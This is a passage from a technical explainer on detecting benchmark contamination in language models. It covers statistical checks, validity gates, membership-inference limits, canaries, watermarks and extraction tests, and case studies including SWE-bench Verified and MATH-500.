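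The planted items should resemble the suspected leak in number of copies, wording and stage of training. A detector that finds items repeated ten times during fine-tuning may miss one that occurred once in pretraining. Outsiders usually can't train a copy of a commercial model, so their only planted controls are texts they published before the developer collected its data.

### Count independent items

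Items that share a source tend to score alike, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions about 250 passages, four on each, and the scores of questions on the same passage have a correlation of 0.5. The effective number of items is

1,000 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 400,

and the standard error is about 1.6 times what a test on 1,000 independent items would assume. Counting each passage once, as 250 items, is simpler and errs on the safe side.

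The count prevents overconfident p-values, but it can miss less obvious links, such as a template that many questions share.

### Four validity gates and what they caught

Shihab and colleagues turned several of these checks into four gates that an audit must pass:

1. Blind separation: a text-only classifier must have an AUC of at most 0.55, or a 95% interval that includes 0.5. For texts from different collections, they set a looser limit of 0.75.
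2. Clean-channel transport: clean texts must score about the same under the contaminated model as under a clean one.
3. Channel stability: the scores of seen texts and of clean texts must not shift as the contaminated share changes.
4. Independence unit: each cluster of related items counts once.

Gates 2 and 3 require a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic below 0.15. This statistic is the largest difference between two groups in the share of scores below any one value. The limit is loose for anyone who wants a low false-positive rate, because a threshold that flags 5% of clean texts under one model could flag almost 20% under the other without exceeding the limit.

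Their first main audit covered six channels, each a combination of a model and a kind of text. The members and non-members came from different collections, and the text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.95 or 0.96 on every channel, so all six failed the first gate. The channels passed every other check. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the audits wrongly flagged between 0.9% and 4.5% of clean benchmarks, and the predicted power closely matched the measured power. Without the blind baseline, the audit would have looked well calibrated even though it might only have been telling two collections apart. The false-positive test couldn't reveal this because it compared clean texts with other clean texts from the same collection.

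A new audit split a single collection at random and trained each model on one half. The blind AUCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.54, but two of the six channels now flagged 28.5% and 57.2% of clean benchmarks instead of 5%. This may be partly because both used questions from SQuAD, where several questions often share a passage. Both channels had passed the blind test, so neither the blind test nor the false-positive check can replace the other.

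The false-positive test was lenient because a channel failed only if there was clear evidence that its false-positive rate was above 5%. Only four of the 12 channels in the last round would have passed a rule that required evidence of an acceptable rate.

### The paired injection study

Shihab and colleagues also planted texts in the SQuAD experiment described earlier, where they subtracted the result of a matched clean run. The effects below are in standard deviations of the clean model's scores.

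| What the model trained on, four copies each | Average effect | Range over five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact questions and answers | 1.01 | 0.90 to 1.07 |
| Paraphrased questions with the same answers | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.84 |
| Items with shuffled word order | 0.44 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
| Answers only | −0.01 | −0.08 to 0.10 |

If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an effect size of 1.01 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, and one of 0.44 corresponds to an AUC of 0.62. Testing a detector only on exact copies will therefore overstate how well it finds reworded leaks.

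The first three effects were clearly above zero and in the same order in all five seeds, but five seeds are too few to establish the order firmly, and the p-value for each step is 0.094 after correction for multiple comparisons. The conditions also differed in more than wording, because the paraphrase condition included only the 138 of 200 items that had a paraphrase two separate language models both judged equivalent to the original.

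The clean runs showed that the apparent answer-only effect, 0.19 before the subtraction, was drift in the baseline. Part of it may have been a chance difference between the two groups of 200 items, which alone has a standard error of 0.1. The subtraction also removes that difference.

The null result for answer-only training applies to one small model trained on four copies of each answer. The study measured whether the leak could be detected, not how much it raised the model's benchmark score, so the result doesn't show that leaked answers are harmless.

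### How many flags are right

A detector can pass every check and still be wrong about most of the items it flags. If 5% of a benchmark's 1,000 items are contaminated, and the detector flags 20% of contaminated items and 5% of clean ones, it will flag about 10 contaminated items and 48 clean ones.

- Of the 50 contaminated items, it flags 10.
- Of the 950 clean items, it flags 47.5 on average.

Only 10 of the 57.5 flags (17%) are correct, even though the detector's error rates are respectable. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, those rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.71, which is higher than any fixed score averaged in the matched OLMo 2 tests.

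In general, if π is the contaminated share, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, the share of correct flags is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

In the example, a flag quadruples the odds of contamination from 1:19 to 4:19, so about 17% of flags are right. If an unnoticed mismatch triples the false-positive rate to 15%, only about 7% are right.

Removing the flagged items hardly helps either. The contaminated share falls from 5% to 4.2%, because 40 of the 50 contaminated items remain.

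Half of the flags would be right if the false-positive rate fell to about 1% with no loss of detection, and nine in ten would be right if it fell to about 0.12%. An auditor who finds no false positives among n clean texts can conclude only that the rate is probably below 3/n, so showing that the rate is as low as about 0.12% would take about 2,600 matched clean texts with no false positives.

Most detectors start from the same token probabilities, so they tend to flag the same predictable texts. Agreement between two detectors is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Two independent flags of this quality would raise the odds to 16 to 19, a probability of 46%.

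### Why a membership score cannot prove training

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that no membership score can give a court convincing evidence about a particular text. Their argument has four steps:

1. The accuser must show that the test has a low false-positive rate, meaning that it would rarely accuse a developer who hadn't used the text.
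2. For a particular text, the relevant comparison is with a counterfactual model that had the same training without that text. The false-positive rate is the chance that such a model would still give the text an incriminating score.
3. Estimating this chance means training such models many times.
4. An outsider can't do this for a commercial model, because the data and training recipe are secret and the computation costs too much.

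Accusers usually measure the false-positive rate on other texts that the model can't have seen. Zhang and colleagues show how this can fail even without sampling noise. Suppose a model that wasn't trained on the disputed text has a loss on it of either 0 or 1, with equal probability, depending on randomness in the training run. On every other unseen text, the loss is always 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 never flags the other texts, so its measured false-positive rate is zero, but it would wrongly flag the disputed text half the time.

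A model's cut-off date is an unreliable way to label texts as in or out of its training data. Texts published after the cut-off differ from older ones, and comparing only texts from just before and just after it covers a narrow period. The developer may also have collected a source long before the official cut-off, in which case texts from that source published just before the cut-off weren't in the training data either.

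The third workaround, which Maini and colleagues proposed for dataset inference, compares a published text with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text changes the rest of the web. They imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could just as easily have picked Leo Osborne. A model trained on none of the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction about him.

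Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that attacks often flag unseen examples that closely resemble a member of the training set. They describe how an accused developer could demonstrate this to a judge in court. The auditor would then be unable to show which of the similar examples the model had trained on.

The argument is convincing for a single work that the claimant chose. It is weaker against an audit of a benchmark whose creators withheld a random half of the items before publication, because the auditor can then estimate the false-positive rate without retraining. The argument also doesn't rule out using scores to choose which texts to investigate further, which Zhang and colleagues accept if a more demanding check follows.

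### Canaries, watermarks and extraction

Zhang and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that avoid the counterfactual model. The first is a canary, a random string that the owner adds to a text before publishing it. A news site might give each article a random nine-digit number or hide a random string in the page's code. The test has three steps:

1. Choose the string at random from a large set of possible strings.
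2. After the model's release, measure its loss on the chosen string and on the alternatives.
3. Rank them from lowest to highest loss, and claim training only if the chosen string is among the first k.

If the model didn't train on the owner's chosen string, its ranking of the strings doesn't depend on which one the owner chose. The chance that the chosen string is among the first k is therefore at most k divided by the number of strings. Flagging a canary only if it ranks first among 1,000 strings gives a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%. This holds however the developer trained the model, as long as the canary hasn't influenced other text on the web.

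The owner has to insert canaries before publication, so they don't help with older works. A developer may also strip out hidden text, and a model may not retain enough of a string it read once to rank it well. A poor rank is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't train on the page.

Benchmarks often carry a fixed canary so that developers can filter out any page containing it. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, uses its canary for detection. Its maintainers search a model's output for the exact string, then for near matches. They score near matches by

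1 − (number of single-character edits) / (length of the longer string).

The canary has 28 characters, but the first 22 spell out the benchmark's name and the word "canary". A model that guessed those and got the other six wrong would still score at least 22/28, or 0.79, so the threshold has to be higher than that.

The same string appears in the public repository and on every unpublished item. If a model reproduces the string, the maintainers can't infer that private items leaked unless they know the model's developer never used the public repository. Separate strings for the public and private parts would remove this ambiguity.

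Watermarking spreads a random signal through the whole text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the text slightly favours the green ones. A model trained on enough watermarked text picks up the same preference, and the text's owner can test whether the model's output contains more green words than expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected this preference reliably when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked. A 5% share is realistic for fine-tuning, but one author's work is a far smaller share of a pretraining corpus. The author must also accept changes to the wording.

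The third kind of evidence is verbatim extraction, in which the model reproduces a long passage from a short prompt. Zhang and colleagues estimate its false-positive rate as roughly

(number of prompts tried) / (number of plausible continuations).

If someone tries 100 prompts and each has a million equally plausible continuations, the chance of a coincidental match is about one in 10,000. The prompt "1 2 3 4" has only one plausible continuation, so a match is not evidence that the model saw the text in training. Nobody can count the plausible continuations in practice, and they are never equally likely. The calculation is mainly useful as a reason to choose a long, unpredictable passage and a short prompt.

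Predictable text is a problem for this test because models can complete it without having trained on that exact sequence. Liu and colleagues found that models could still complete some sequences after they were deleted from the training data, including a numbered list of US presidents and a calendar of December dates. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated their set-up on a small OLMo 2 model and found that many of the passages it could complete were software licences and other boilerplate. Even a long, distinctive match shows only that the model trained on the passage somewhere, possibly in a quotation or a pirated copy rather than on the owner's website.

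### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Extraction played a large part in OpenAI's decision to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a major benchmark. The company announced the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). The benchmark consists of 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model sees a bug report and the code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests.

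One reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. GPT-5 knew the problem and the original human-written fix, and had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details. One judge model rated how much the other model revealed. For cases rated as strong contamination, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. Staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

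Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.2 all reproduced details of some problems or fixes. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini produced the wording of the bug report and the exact fix. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word. The GPT-5.2 example is less convincing because the prompt included most of the problem's title, and a good programmer could have guessed the short fix from that.

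The hidden tests provided a second kind of evidence. Some require details that the problem statement never mentions, such as the name of a new parameter. A model is unlikely to guess these details, so they work like accidental canaries. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included the detail that the required parameter had been added around version 4.1 of the software.

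This evidence shows that the models had seen some of the fixes, but they may have seen them in the projects' public code rather than in the benchmark itself. This hardly matters to an evaluator, since the answers leaked either way. It matters more that OpenAI gave examples but didn't report how many of the 500 problems were affected. OpenAI also ran the same procedure on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where contamination was much rarer and no model reproduced a complete fix. This suggests that the procedure doesn't find contamination everywhere.

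SWE-bench Verified also had flawed problems, which would have been a strong reason to drop it even without the contamination. OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own model tests, now also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

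### MATH-500 compared with new problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, investigated why Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 even when reinforcement learning rewarded them at random. They suspected that the models had memorised the benchmark, so they gave them the first part of each problem and counted how often they reproduced the rest exactly. They repeated the test on LiveMathBench, a set of 100 problems released after the models.

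| Model | Problems | Given 80% | Given 60% | Given 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LiveMathBench | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

Each comparison rules out a different explanation. Llama would have completed more of the MATH-500 problems if they were just easy to complete, and Qwen would have completed some of the new problems if it were just good at guessing how maths problems end. Given only 60% of each problem, Qwen also produced the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 2% on LiveMathBench.

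Results from giving the model 80% of a problem are less reliable because so little text is left to complete. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) found that at 80%, exact matching wrongly flags 8.6% of problems that the models can't have seen. It recommends giving at most 60% of a problem, leaving at least 15 words, and testing new problems in the same style. It also warns against trusting a negative result, because models fine-tuned from heavily flagged base models could reproduce almost nothing despite the earlier contamination.

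Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations, so that no model could have seen them. Reinforcement learning with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results on these problems, but random rewards did not reliably improve them. They conclude that random rewards had helped on MATH-500 by getting Qwen to recall memorised answers.

The completion test is stronger evidence of contamination than this experiment. The generated problems are long calculations, whereas MATH-500 has varied competition questions. Close answers also earned partial credit on the calculations, while MATH-500 answers were rewarded only as right or wrong. Either difference could have changed the effect of random rewards.

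*CleanScore* (2026) describes a closer comparison. Auditors rewrite each public question in two ways, keeping the facts, numbers and answer the same, then measure how much better the model does on the original. They do the same with control questions that have never been public. If the model does 8 points better on the original benchmark questions than on the rewrites, and 5 points better on the original control questions, the rewriting probably explains most of the 8-point gap. Under this protocol, auditors can claim contamination only if the benchmark gap exceeds the control gap by more than a margin fixed in advance. The protocol can't detect a model that has learned a question's content as well as its wording, because that model would do equally well on every version.

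New questions with new answers avoid that problem only until someone publishes them. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) warns that a benchmark "generated in the morning is acquirable that evening".
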